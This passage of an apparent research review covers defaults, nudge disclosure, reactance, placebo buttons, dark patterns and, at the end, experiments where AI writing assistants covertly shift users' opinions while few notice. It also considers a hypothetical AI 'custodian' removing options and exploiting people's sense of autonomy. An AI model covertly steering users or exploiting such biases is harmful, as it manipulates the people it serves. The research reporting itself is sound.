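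The choices also mattered little to most participants. Michaelsen expects the effect of a notice to depend on whether the default suits the chooser's own values and interests, which few experiments have varied. There are some hints that a notice may leave a default's effect intact when people are content with the default but cancel it when they would object. In one of Steffel and colleagues' experiments, a notice made people less likely to accept luxury features in an imaginary flat, but not energy-saving ones. Loewenstein and colleagues' participants moved mostly away from the default that fewer of them seemed to want. A conference poster by Chew (2023) suggests that learning of a medical default that conflicted with their preferences made people keener to record their own wishes, partly because of reactance.

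A default can fail in this way only because people are free to reject it. An AI custodian that removed dangerous options altogether would not depend on anyone's cooperation, so announcing the removal would not make it less effective. But people who disliked the arrangement could not respond by choosing something else, so the negative effect of disclosure would be on how they felt about it.

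## How free people feel when nudged, and how they react on finding out

Someone who learns of a nudge may keep her choice and still resent the person who steered it, so researchers have also asked people how free they feel. People asked to imagine being nudged expect to lose some autonomy, at least when someone explains the nudge to them, but people who have just made a nudged choice seldom report a loss. Much less is known about people who find out afterwards, and the results are less reassuring.

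### Expected and experienced autonomy

In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) studied both how people expect to feel when nudged and how they do feel, using one small request. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked whether they would fill in a longer version of the questionnaire, which would take five more minutes for no extra pay. Some found "Longer Version" already selected, others read that most people chose the longer version (a *social norm nudge*), and the rest saw a neutral question.

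The researchers measured autonomy with four statements adapted from a questionnaire about exercise, such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself". People rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their score was the average. Five more statements, such as "It was the right decision", measured satisfaction.

The 451 people in the first study imagined the request, then read an explanation of how its presentation might influence them. Expected autonomy averaged 3.80 with either nudge and 3.96 without one, and neither gap was statistically significant. In the second study, 454 people answered the request for real and got no explanation. The default raised agreement to the longer version from 45% with the neutral question to 61%, but autonomy scores averaged 3.83 overall and did not differ reliably between the groups.

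The third study had 1,322 participants and combined both approaches. Among those who only imagined the request, expected autonomy was 3.90 without a default, 3.78 with an unexplained default and 3.69 with an explained one. Only the drop to 3.69 was statistically significant, at 0.31 standard deviations. Among those who made the choice for real, neither the default nor the explanation made a detectable difference to autonomy or satisfaction. The first group therefore predicted a loss of autonomy that the second did not report. The predicted loss was mild, since people at 3.69 still mostly agreed that the choice would be their own.

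The default in the third study did not reliably change what people chose. About 43% of participants agreed to the longer version without the default and 49% with it, whether or not the researchers explained it. People have little reason to feel less free if a nudge has not changed their choice. The unexplained default did work on participants who remembered seeing a preselected option, and they felt no less autonomous, but the explained default did not work even on those who remembered it. None of the three studies therefore shows how people feel when a default they know about has steered them.

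Another team's three experiments, with 2,083 people in all, come closer. In the first two, participants chose ten appliances for an imaginary flat, each available in a standard version or a greener one that cost more. In the third, they decided whether to keep a real bonus of 20 cents or give it to hurricane relief. Some people had the green or generous option as the default, some had the opposite default, and some had no default and had to make a choice. In the last two experiments, half the participants read beforehand that the format could influence their choice, and in which direction.

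In the second experiment, people who had read and understood this notice still took 7.3 green appliances on average when these were the default, compared with 4.7 when they had to pick. Their autonomy scores were 7.84 and 7.79 on a nine-point scale. People knew about this default and it still steered them, a combination missing from Wachner and colleagues' studies, yet they felt no less autonomous. However, they were choosing for an imaginary flat. When real money was involved, 44% of people donated if donating was the default, 36% if they had to pick and 26% if keeping the bonus was the default. Autonomy was practically identical in the three groups (7.92, 7.92 and 7.90), but among those who had understood the notice, the default's effect on donations was too small to distinguish from chance.

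The notices in the donation experiment slightly lowered people's sense of autonomy, from 7.99 to 7.84. Most of this drop came from people who had no default. Perhaps reading about influence makes people doubt that they chose freely, even when nobody steered them.

The one partial exception to these null results is a 2020 study by Arvanitis and colleagues, who asked 139 people to choose an imaginary health insurance plan. With three plans on offer, people who found one already selected scored lower on only one of three measures of autonomy, and the difference disappeared when there were nine plans. With about 35 people in each group and several measures, a single low score could easily be chance. By contrast, Weijers, Wachner and de Koning (2024), in *The effect of a default nudge on experienced and expected autonomy*, tested a food-donation default outside the laboratory. They too found that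 people expected to feel less autonomous but did not when they experienced the nudge. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues' meta-analysis of disclosure likewise found no clear effect on outcomes other than choices.

### Why people expect a loss

Wachner and colleagues attribute the gloomy predictions to a general tendency to overestimate how strongly events will affect our feelings and how long we will mind something unpleasant. But the worry also depends on what researchers tell people. In earlier studies with 455, 601 and 750 people, reported in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020) found that people expected a default to reduce their autonomy but did not expect this of a social norm nudge. The explanation participants read said that most people are unaware of such influences. Participants worried less when the explanation was left out, and the researchers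 concluded that the remark about unawareness was the main cause of the worry.

People thus seem to object mainly to the idea of someone steering them without their knowledge. If so, explaining a default in a questionnaire reminds them that nudges usually go unnoticed, and because they are only imagining the choice, they have nothing to do except think about the influence. Someone who reads the explanation before making a real choice knows about the nudge, can accept or reject the default, and may well conclude that only other people fail to notice nudges.

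The predictions still matter because most people form their opinion of a policy by imagining it, and they vote and complain on that basis. They would judge an AI custodian the same way before it took charge. The results suggest that they might expect to mind small, explained nudges more than they actually would. Nobody in these studies lost an option, so the results give no reason to doubt people's expectation that they would mind losing important ones.

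### What the questionnaires could miss

The null result may mean that the four-item scale is too blunt, but the samples, at least, were large enough. The researchers combined their appliance and donation experiments and compared people who had the green or generous default with people who had no default, 1,350 in all. They could rule out a loss of autonomy greater than about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a third of the loss that Wachner and colleagues' participants had predicted for an explained default.

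The scores are also close to the top of the scale, at almost 8 out of 9, which can hide differences. But scores on scales of this kind do change. Wachner and colleagues' scores fell when people imagined an explained default, and those who felt more pressure to choose the longer version reported less autonomy (a correlation of about −.25).

A more serious problem is that the statements measure whether a choice expresses oneself, not whether anyone guided it, a difference captured by Toida's distinction between "I decided" and "I was not guided". The donation experiment measured both. People with the donation default were more likely to say that the format was trying to influence them, with an average of 2.95 out of 9 compared with 2.55 for those who had to pick. Yet they hardly objected more (2.64 against 2.47) and felt just as autonomous. Together, these results suggest that some people detect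 the influence but still regard the choice as their own. The cause may have reduced objections, since few people want to complain about hurricane relief.

The researchers also raise the possibility of an "autonomy bias", whereby people assume that they are the origin of what they do unless they have strong evidence to the contrary. They reply that if people are the proper judges of their own autonomy, such a bias is no objection. That reply may satisfy someone asking whether people accept being nudged, but a custodian could exploit the same bias to make people feel freer than they are.

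The stakes were also trivial. People were deciding about five minutes, 20 cents or an imaginary dishwasher, and could reject the default with a click or two. Wachner and colleagues admit that this limits their results, and suspect it is why people in their 2021 studies predicted a smaller loss of autonomy than in 2020, when the imaginary choices involved regular payments. The kind of influence matters too. Bruns and Perino found in 2019 that a default felt more threatening to freedom than a recommendation to do the same thing, but less threatening than an order. Removing options, as a custodian would, is closer to giving an order.

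### How reactance arises

Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, explains in more detail when people will mind being steered. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) sets out the theory's steps.

Reactance begins with a freedom, which in this theory is a belief. A person must know that an option is open to her and believe she is able to take it. An office worker who buys a fizzy drink in the canteen every day has this freedom, but a colleague who doesn't know the canteen sells them does not, and will feel no reactance if they disappear.

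The next step is a threat, which is anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise. A ban is an obvious example, but a poster urging staff to drink water can also be a threat, because almost any attempt at persuasion puts some pressure on its audience. The person only has to perceive a threat. *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* (2018) points out that people can feel reactance whenever they think someone is trying to change what they do, even if, as defenders of defaults often argue, defaults leave every option open.

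The threat then produces reactance, which should be stronger the more important the freedom is to the person. Some people are also more prone to reactance by temperament, and a common questionnaire, the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, measures this with items such as "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted" (*Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*).

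Finally, the person tries to restore the freedom. She may do so directly, by drinking more cola than before. If she can't, she may do so indirectly, by coming to like cola more, enjoying watching a colleague drink one, deciding that the canteen manager is a fool, denying that sugar is a problem, or asserting herself over something related, such as cake. Only the direct response shows up in what people choose, so a trial that records choices alone will miss the worker who takes the water but no longer trusts the manager.

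For decades, researchers inferred reactance whenever a message backfired, because Brehm thought it could not be measured. This made the theory hard to refute. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed measuring reactance as a blend of anger and negative thoughts. People rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and write down the thoughts they had while reading it. Separate questions measure the perceived threat to freedom, with items such as "the message tried to make a decision for me". Reynolds-Tylus reports that a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people supported treating anger and negative thoughts as a blend.

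People can be angry for other reasons. *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, which tested humorous appeals, found that humour affected this blend of anger and criticism even apart from any threat to freedom, and concludes that the usual measure partly captures other kinds of resistance. When a study reports "reactance" without measuring whether people felt their freedom was threatened, it may have found only that they disliked the message.

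### How strong reactance is

The largest body of evidence comes from studies that compare forceful wording ("you must") with milder wording in health messages and similar appeals. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. The effects below are correlations.

| Relation | Number of results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | 28 | .21 |
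| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | 25 | .17 |
| Forceful wording and reactance overall | 53 | .20 |
| Stressing losses rather than gains, and reactance overall | 12 | −.02 |
| Anger and being persuaded | 42 | −.23 |
| Negative thoughts and being persuaded | 39 | −.18 |

A correlation of .20 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between people who read the forceful message and those who read the mild one, a moderate effect at best. The effect varied with the medium and with whether the message was about something people do repeatedly. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 results from 10,658 people and also found broad support for the theory, though results differed widely between studies and varied with age, gender and the type of sample.

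Li and Shi found a correlation between anger and persuasion: angrier people were less persuaded. *Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University announcement, says they found that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what they are told. The correlations do not establish that, because angrier people would also have been less persuaded if they had ignored the advice. They also do not show whether the anger or the disagreement came first, since people who already disagree with a message are more likely to be annoyed by it.

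These figures set a rough upper limit on the reactance that a polite notice about a nudge should provoke. A sentence such as "we preselected this option to encourage donations" puts much less pressure on people than "you must donate", so it should cause less than 0.4 standard deviations of reactance, perhaps too little for a small trial to detect. That fits the climate experiment by Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, where notices had no detectable effect on anger.

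Giving people a reason for the default may reduce reactance further. Ge and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Standard Defaults*, ran three studies of imaginary online shopping in which the greener product was the default. In one version, shoppers also learned why the shop recommended it (a lower carbon footprint, for example) and who might prefer the alternative, such as people more concerned about saving money. These shoppers suspected manipulation less, felt less compelled and chose the green product more often, though the benefit faded for products people do not usually think of as green. The message also openly invited shoppers to refuse, which may have mattered as much as the reason.

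Explanations do not always have this effect. In *On nudging and psychological reactance*, Just and Gabrielyan (2025) repeated a well-known laboratory nudge for reducing snacking, and the participants who were told its purpose showed signs of reactance. Another part of the experiment tested whether the nudge could be sold. Most people preferred the nudged product, but the nudge no longer worked once it was disclosed, so people may resist help with eating less even when they like the idea of it.

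### Restrictions that might still be stopped

Reactance also depends on whether fighting back seems worthwhile. Psychologists had claimed both that people rebel against restrictions and that people talk themselves into approving of them. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) suspected that the response depends on how certain the restriction is. In one of their experiments, participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. When a restriction was sure to come into effect, people viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did and cared less about the freedom they were losing. When it was not yet certain, they viewed it less favourably than the comparison group and cared more about that freedom. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that wanting the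 forbidden thing more is useful only to someone who still has a chance of keeping it.

A Dutch episode fits this pattern. In late 2016, one chamber of parliament passed a bill to make people organ donors unless they registered an objection, though the other chamber had yet to vote. *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* reports that about 40 times as many residents registered as non-donors that month as in earlier months. Some of this may not have been reactance, because people who objected to donation could do nothing under the old system, and the bill gave them a reason to record their objection. But others who had already agreed to donate withdrew, although the bill did not affect them, which is hard to explain except as a protest. These people were also responding to a public political fight, and a notice beside a tick box is unlikely to provoke people as strongly.

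*Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) connects Laurin's finding with Brehm's later theory that people try hardest when a goal is difficult but possible. Reactance should then be weakest when a freedom is either very easy or impossible to restore. Most nudges should provoke little anger because they are easy to undo, often by unticking a box. A custodian's restrictions would be at the other extreme. If the theory is right, its wards might be calmer about limits they knew to be permanent than about limits a campaign could change. They might also come to value the lost options less, in which case their contentment would be poor evidence about what they had given up.

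Schumpe and Leander propose avoiding reactance by offering people another way to get what the forbidden behaviour gave them. In one study, Schumpe and other colleagues made thrill-seekers less willing to support political violence by showing them a peaceful but exciting way to pursue the same cause. The participants had not lost any freedom, so the study is a better test of whether the substitute works than of whether it prevents reactance. The proposal also requires the manager to know what people wanted from the forbidden behaviour. For example, a climber will accept a cable car as a substitute if they climb for the view, but not if they climb for the danger.

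### Learning about a nudge afterwards

In March 2024 four researchers in Japan tested what people do when they learn about a default only after choosing. They asked each of 2,791 adults to make one imaginary yes-or-no choice about ordering a low-salt meal, signing an organ donor card, or having one of two vaccinations. For most of them, "yes" was already ticked. After they answered, the researchers told them that this way of asking leads many people to say yes, and let them choose again between two unticked boxes. A smaller group chose once, without a default.

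| Choice | "Yes" without a default | "Yes" with the default | Switched to "no" after disclosure | "Yes" in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-salt meal | 44% | 58% | 32% | 42% |
| Organ donation | 52% | 55% | 22% | 45% |
| Covid-19 vaccine | 66% | 77% | 19% | 63% |
| Vaccine against another virus | 69% | 77% | 14% | 66% |
| All four | 58% | 67% | 21% | 54% |

Of those who had accepted the default, 21% changed their minds when asked again after the disclosure. This erased the default's effect: the final share saying yes was 54%, slightly below the 58% among people who had never seen a default. The fall may not be a backlash against the disclosure. The gap between 54% and 58% is small enough to be chance, and the rest of the fall could have happened without any disclosure, because the second question had no default. If people had simply answered it afresh, about 58% would have said yes.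 To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that answered twice and heard nothing in between.

Comparing different wordings of the disclosure partly separates its effect from that of being asked again, because everyone who saw a default faced the same second question. Some people learned only how such defaults work. Others also read that the government had wanted them to say yes for the public good, or that a private party with a stake in the answer, such as a restaurant or a drug company, had arranged the default. Across the four choices, 17% of those who had accepted the default switched after the plain explanation, compared with 24% after reading about the government and, surprisingly, about as many (23%) after reading about the private party. Being asked again cannot explain that difference, so the disclosure had some effect of its own. The difference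 came almost entirely from the two vaccination choices.

The researchers suggest that distrust of experts after the pandemic played a part, and that Japanese people may be more alert than Westerners to the person behind an influence. They did not test either idea in this study, or ask participants whether they felt angry or less free. Someone who switches may be restoring a threatened freedom, but she may also just be correcting an answer she gave without much thought.

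The earlier evidence was more favourable to defaults. Loewenstein and colleagues' default on medical forms kept part of its influence after disclosure, even on a blank form. Perhaps people had come to believe in their first answers, or were reluctant to contradict themselves on such a serious matter. Other studies of after-the-fact disclosure also found that people mostly kept their choices but thought worse of whoever had set the default. That lower opinion is one of the indirect responses that reactance theory describes. It does not hurt the nudger in the trial, where the choice is already made, but it would matter a great deal to an institution that had to deal with the same people again.

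Finding out about a nudge can also change how people see themselves. *The Impact of Nudge Awareness on Self-Perceptions*, by Haltman, Reczek and Lamberton, reports eight studies in which people made a nudged choice, or read about one as if it were theirs, and half of them then learned about the nudge. Compared with people who weren't told, those who learned that a menu had steered them toward fattening food thought themselves more health-conscious, and those who learned that they had been nudged to give to charity thought themselves less charitable. According to Haltman and colleagues, people held the nudge responsible for what they had done, so they no longer saw the choice as saying much about them.

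The shift in health-consciousness was largest when the researchers assigned the choice. In a study of 402 people who imagined ordering an unhealthy dish, health-consciousness averaged 4.28 among those who knew of the nudge and 2.97 among the others. The shift was modest when 338 students actually picked fruit or a chocolate bar and received it, with averages of 3.64 among those who knew and 3.29 among the others. In a similar study of 455 people who chose from a menu, only those fairly prone to reactance showed the shift.

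This loss differs from the one the autonomy questionnaires measure. Participants in those studies answered right after choosing, and most said the choice expressed who they were. Haltman's participants looked back at a choice with new information and concluded that it expressed who they were less, or not at all. This is a comfort to people who chose badly, and it may even be good for them to hear that the menu was partly to blame, but it takes some of the credit from people who chose well. A person who discovered that somebody had steered her toward her career, her town and her friends would have far more to disown than someone steered toward a chocolate bar, and no experiment has come close to testing how she would react.

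## Buttons, settings and consultations in everyday use that change little or nothing

Everyday controls that do little or nothing give people time to become suspicious, which experiments rarely do. A commuter may press the same dead button for years and can ask her neighbours whether it has ever worked for them, whereas a participant in an experiment usually meets a managed choice once and leaves without talking to the other participants. The evidence from everyday use is messier, since much of it comes from journalists, heating installers and volunteers with a grievance. It suggests that these controls please people less than early research implied, and that people who have met a few may come to distrust controls that work.

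### Crossing buttons and thermostats

Many pedestrian crossings in American cities have a button that no longer does anything. *Why the Crosswalk Buttons in Your City May Not Work*, an ABC News report carried by East Idaho News, cites an estimate from New York's transport department that about 100 of the city's buttons work, or 9% of the total. At the other crossings, the walk signal appears on a fixed cycle whether or not anyone presses the button. A pedestrian who presses and waits always gets the signal, so it is easy to believe that pressing helped, much as in the older experiments with a button and a light.

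Chicago left dead pedestrian buttons in place through oversight, although journalists' common name for them, "placebo buttons", suggests they are there to keep pedestrians happy. WBEZ's *Mixed Signals* (2016) looked into one that had been dead for at least five years beneath a sign telling people to push it. A city transport official called removing it "one of those clean-up jobs" that should have happened and didn't, and said the city did not know how many more there might be.

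Some people apparently learn that a button does nothing. Most of the buttons in downtown Boston have no effect, and the head of a pedestrians' group told CBS News that mostly tourists pressed them. But traffic engineers in Erie, Bethlehem and Philadelphia told a reporter for WHYY's *Streetsplainer* that their buttons worked, or at least should, although many people assume they don't. Someone who has read about New York's buttons and therefore doesn't press may wait longer than necessary in a city where the buttons work. These reports contain no counts of who pressed and no data on how much control pedestrians felt they had.

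The evidence on office thermostats is weaker still. The popular claim that 90% of them are dummies came from one specialist quoted in the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *Thermo fraud*, a discussion on a heating installers' forum. The trade paper ACHR News asked visitors to its website whether they had ever installed a dummy thermostat, and 51 of 70 said yes. The poll shows that the practice exists, but installers who had fitted a dummy were more likely to answer, and one in a whole career was enough for a yes.

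One installer, in Tennessee, connected a thermostat to an air line that ended inside a beam. The employee who had been complaining could now adjust "her own temperature" and hear the air hiss, and he never heard another word about it. She may have felt more comfortable, or she may have decided that she would get no more help. Her silence doesn't show which, since people can notice something and not mention it, as happened with the swapped photographs. A proper test would ask people how comfortable they felt in the same room with a working thermostat, a dummy or none, and the installers' stories include no such comparison.

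### Sliders that shuffle a feed

Researchers have tested empty controls more carefully on social media, where users can't easily tell whether a setting has worked. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts in their Twitter feed were. For some, it only shuffled the posts. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match their settings, they often blamed themselves. The researchers also found that the real settings on people's own accounts made little difference to their satisfaction. People relied more on tricks such as scrolling quickly to see what they wanted.

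In the slider experiment, the empty control raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, which is a large effect. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment by a team that included Vaccaro, found almost no effect. In it, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a slider that shuffled the posts, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The biggest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on the same scale, and even that was between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no control.

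One reason is that only 28% of people given the fake slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of scoring high on feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and they were slightly more satisfied as a result. People who left it alone were no more satisfied than people without one. The swap button didn't help either, so the pleasure of clicking cannot explain the effect. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people who expected the slider to improve their feed moved it, and then felt that they had improved the feed. This is plausible, but people chose whether to use the slider, so users and non-users may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

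The 2018 result may have been larger because the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time. Anyone who moved the slider, even the fake one, saw new posts, while people without a slider were stuck with the same ten. In the newer experiment, people could find more posts by scrolling. If that explains the difference, the fake slider in the 2018 study was useful, though not in the way its label described.

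Hsu and colleagues also ran follow-up experiments and analysed 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds. The effect on satisfaction was again small. These participants felt more in control when they had a slider, even if they never touched it, but those who left it alone did not enjoy the feed more. A minute of Twitter may not be unpleasant enough for an unused control to bring relief, as it seemed to in the aircraft noise experiment.

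A minute is also too short for anyone to find out that a setting is fake. Facebook's users had more time with a setting that was supposed to share their data only with friends but also shared it with outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Hsu and colleagues suggest that experiences like this can produce the opposite of a placebo effect, and mention people who believe they still see personalised adverts after switching them off.

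Game players may mind less. Hsu and colleagues cite an experiment by Denisova and Cook in which power-ups that did nothing made players feel more immersed, though the players may just have enjoyed collecting shiny objects. Story games often use a subtler method. The player picks a line of dialogue, another character reacts to it, and the branches then rejoin at the same next scene. *Achieving the Illusion of Agency* (Fendt and colleagues, 2012) compared a text story that really branched with one that acknowledged players' choices but continued the same way whatever they chose, and players reported similar levels of agency in both. But a small experiment can easily miss a difference, and players who replay the game and choose differently can discover the trick.

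### Feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

The feedback buttons on video platforms are real, but users often suspect they are fake. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an audit of the buttons YouTube users can press to reject a recommendation. Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* describes a survey of 2,757 volunteers. Among those who had used the controls, 39.3% thought their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% thought they had changed, and 23.0% had mixed experiences. The volunteers had installed a tool called RegretsReporter, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most users.

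Their comments show that people who doubted the official controls still put a good deal of work into getting control by other means. Few of them gave up on YouTube. Many logged out before watching certain videos, opened separate accounts, or searched for worthy topics in the hope that the recommendations would follow. Some even avoided videos they wanted to see, for fear of getting dozens more like them. One wrote, "I feel punished for proactively trying to change the algorithm's behavior." When unwanted videos returned, some people blamed the algorithm, and others blamed themselves for having clicked on the wrong thing.

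Mozilla also tested whether the suspicion was justified. Its tool added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube for volunteers, whom it randomly divided into five groups. For four groups, pressing the button secretly operated one of YouTube's own controls. For the fifth, the button was a placebo that did nothing, which gave a baseline. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that research assistants then reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos to judge whether later recommendations resembled the rejected ones. Mozilla surveyed people when they installed the tool, before they had used the button, so nobody knows whether pressing the placebo made them feel any better.

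A second audit reached a more favourable verdict. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 139 automated accounts. Each one watched 40 videos on a political or antireligious topic and then tried 40 times to get rid of that topic by one method. The researchers also asked American users how effective they had found each button. The table combines these results with the percentages in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*

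| Button | Similar recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Topic removed from the home page (Liu and colleagues) | Users' rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45% | 2.52 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |

The 11% and 88% figures for "Not interested" may both be right. The automated accounts used the button without fail against a single topic and did not go on watching it. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it and otherwise used YouTube as usual, which could have sent contradictory signals. Liu and colleagues also took their 88% from the first ten recommendations on the home page. None of the buttons had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video that was already playing, and Mozilla also found the controls weaker there. Mozilla's figure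 is therefore closer to what ordinary users got, though a determined user might achieve 88% on the home page.

Liu and colleagues point out that users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", contrary to the audit. But this ranking fits Mozilla's results rather well, so the users may have judged correctly from their own experience. A bigger obstacle was that 44% of those surveyed had not known the "Not interested" button existed.

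Users may also be frustrated because they expect the controls to do more than YouTube intended. A user who rejects one horror clip, for example, may think she has rejected all horror videos. Responding to Mozilla, a YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the newest audit, again found that the "Not interested" button works, this time on TikTok. The researchers trained an automated account to like cooking videos, then copied its viewing history to other accounts so that they could compare how identical users' feeds responded to different behavior. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not interested". The last figure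 was not reliably different from that of an account that had never shown any interest in cooking. But users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger down on the video to find the button.

The effect was also reversible. In 15 further experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts that had been rejecting a topic began to watch it again. The topic returned in 11 experiments for accounts that had only skipped the videos, and in five for those that had pressed "Not interested". TikTok can reasonably treat renewed watching as renewed interest, but someone trying to give up betting might want her earlier refusal to outweigh a lapse. Kaplan and colleagues add that a button can have a measurable effect and still disappoint the people who use it.

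Users mostly cannot see the effect of their feedback. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 12 of 15 interviewees were dissatisfied because they could not tell whether the platform had processed their feedback. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that "Not interested" was the most common form of deliberate feedback among its interviewees, though some found that platforms responded slowly or poorly. An AI custodian could have the same problem even with choices that did count, because people who could not trace a result back to their choices might not believe they had influenced it.

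### Being heard after the decision

Platforms also let users appeal when a moderator removes a post. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that being able to appeal did not make people see the system as fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable. This is surprising because a well-known experiment suggests that people value being heard even when it is too late to change the decision.

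In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work toward a goal that the experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards could no longer affect the goal, but they still rated the procedure fairer than those who had no say did. People seem to value having a say partly for reasons other than influence, perhaps because being listened to is a sign of respect.

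In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel studied real workplaces for what they call "pseudo voice", in which managers invite opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who thought their managers would ignore their input spoke up less, and speaking up less was associated with more conflict among colleagues.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of an invitation depends on what it leads people to expect. The students who spoke late knew that the goal was already set, so nobody was pretending to need their advice. The employees suspected that an apparent request for their advice was a sham. An honest offer to listen can be courteous even if it changes nothing, but a false offer of influence wastes people's time and treats them as gullible. The employees had also had time to see what happened to earlier suggestions,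 while the students had only a single session.

The studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. Lind and colleagues measured how fair a procedure seemed, but a student might call it fair and still not bother to speak next time. De Vries and colleagues relied on a survey, so the suspicion may not have caused the conflict. Employees in a quarrelsome team may be quicker to assume bad faith. The result on appeals is also hard to reconcile with the others. Perhaps an appeal raises hopes of a different decision, so that being heard is no longer enough.

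On this evidence, a custodian that had already settled its limits would do better to admit they were fixed than to stage a consultation about them, particularly if it meant to ask people more than once.

### Sign-up screens that push

Commercial websites manage choices with less concern for fairness. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term *dark patterns* in 2010 for interface tricks that get people to do things they did not mean to, such as a false warning that stock is running low. The user's choice still takes effect, unlike with a dead button, but these tricks make one option harder to find, understand or take.

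The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well dark patterns work in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). In their first experiment, they offered a large sample of American adults a data protection plan that would supposedly cost money after a free period. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group faced mild tricks, including an "accept" button marked as recommended and extra steps to refuse. A third group faced aggressive tricks. People in this group who tried to refuse had to sit through several screens of information about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question.

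Among people who saw no tricks, 11.3% accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% of those who saw mild tricks and 41.9% of those who saw aggressive ones. The aggressive tricks noticeably worsened people's mood, but people who saw the mild ones were about as content as those who saw none. This agrees with reactance theory, in which pressure provokes people only if they perceive it. It also means a company can more than double its sign-ups with mild tricks without hearing many complaints.

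The participants' calm is not a sign that they approved of the method, because Luguri and Strahilevitz asked about mood soon after the decision, when people had little reason to look back at how the screens had steered them. Someone who finds a monthly charge on her bank statement six months later has much more reason to do so, but the experiment never charged anybody.

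## Hidden steering by AI systems: what users notice and how they respond

An AI assistant can tailor its steering to one person and change its approach when that person objects, whereas a sign-up screen steers every visitor the same way. Researchers have built assistants that quietly favour an opinion or a product, then measured how far people follow them and how many notice. In most of these experiments, fewer than a third of people noticed. The steering worked best when people came to the assistant with something to write or decide. It had very little effect in a long experiment where the assistant had to wait for the relevant subject to come up.

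### Writing assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that offered to continue their sentences and leaned either for or against social media. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue its side, though on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without its help. Their opinions also shifted, by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

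To find out who had noticed, the researchers asked whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of people disagreed when the suggestions supported their view, and 30% when the suggestions opposed it. This is a rough measure of noticing, because someone who thinks social media is harmful may find a series of complaints about it reasonable and still see that they are one-sided. But people also underrated the effect on themselves. About a third of those who got suggestions supporting their view, and a fifth of those who got opposing ones, thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

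*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, involving 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with an AI assistant that favoured testing. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing moved less, so the information alone cannot explain the shift. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions moved towards its position. Roughly three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

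The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some people before writing that the assistant was biased, and told others right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was "very surprised", since similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

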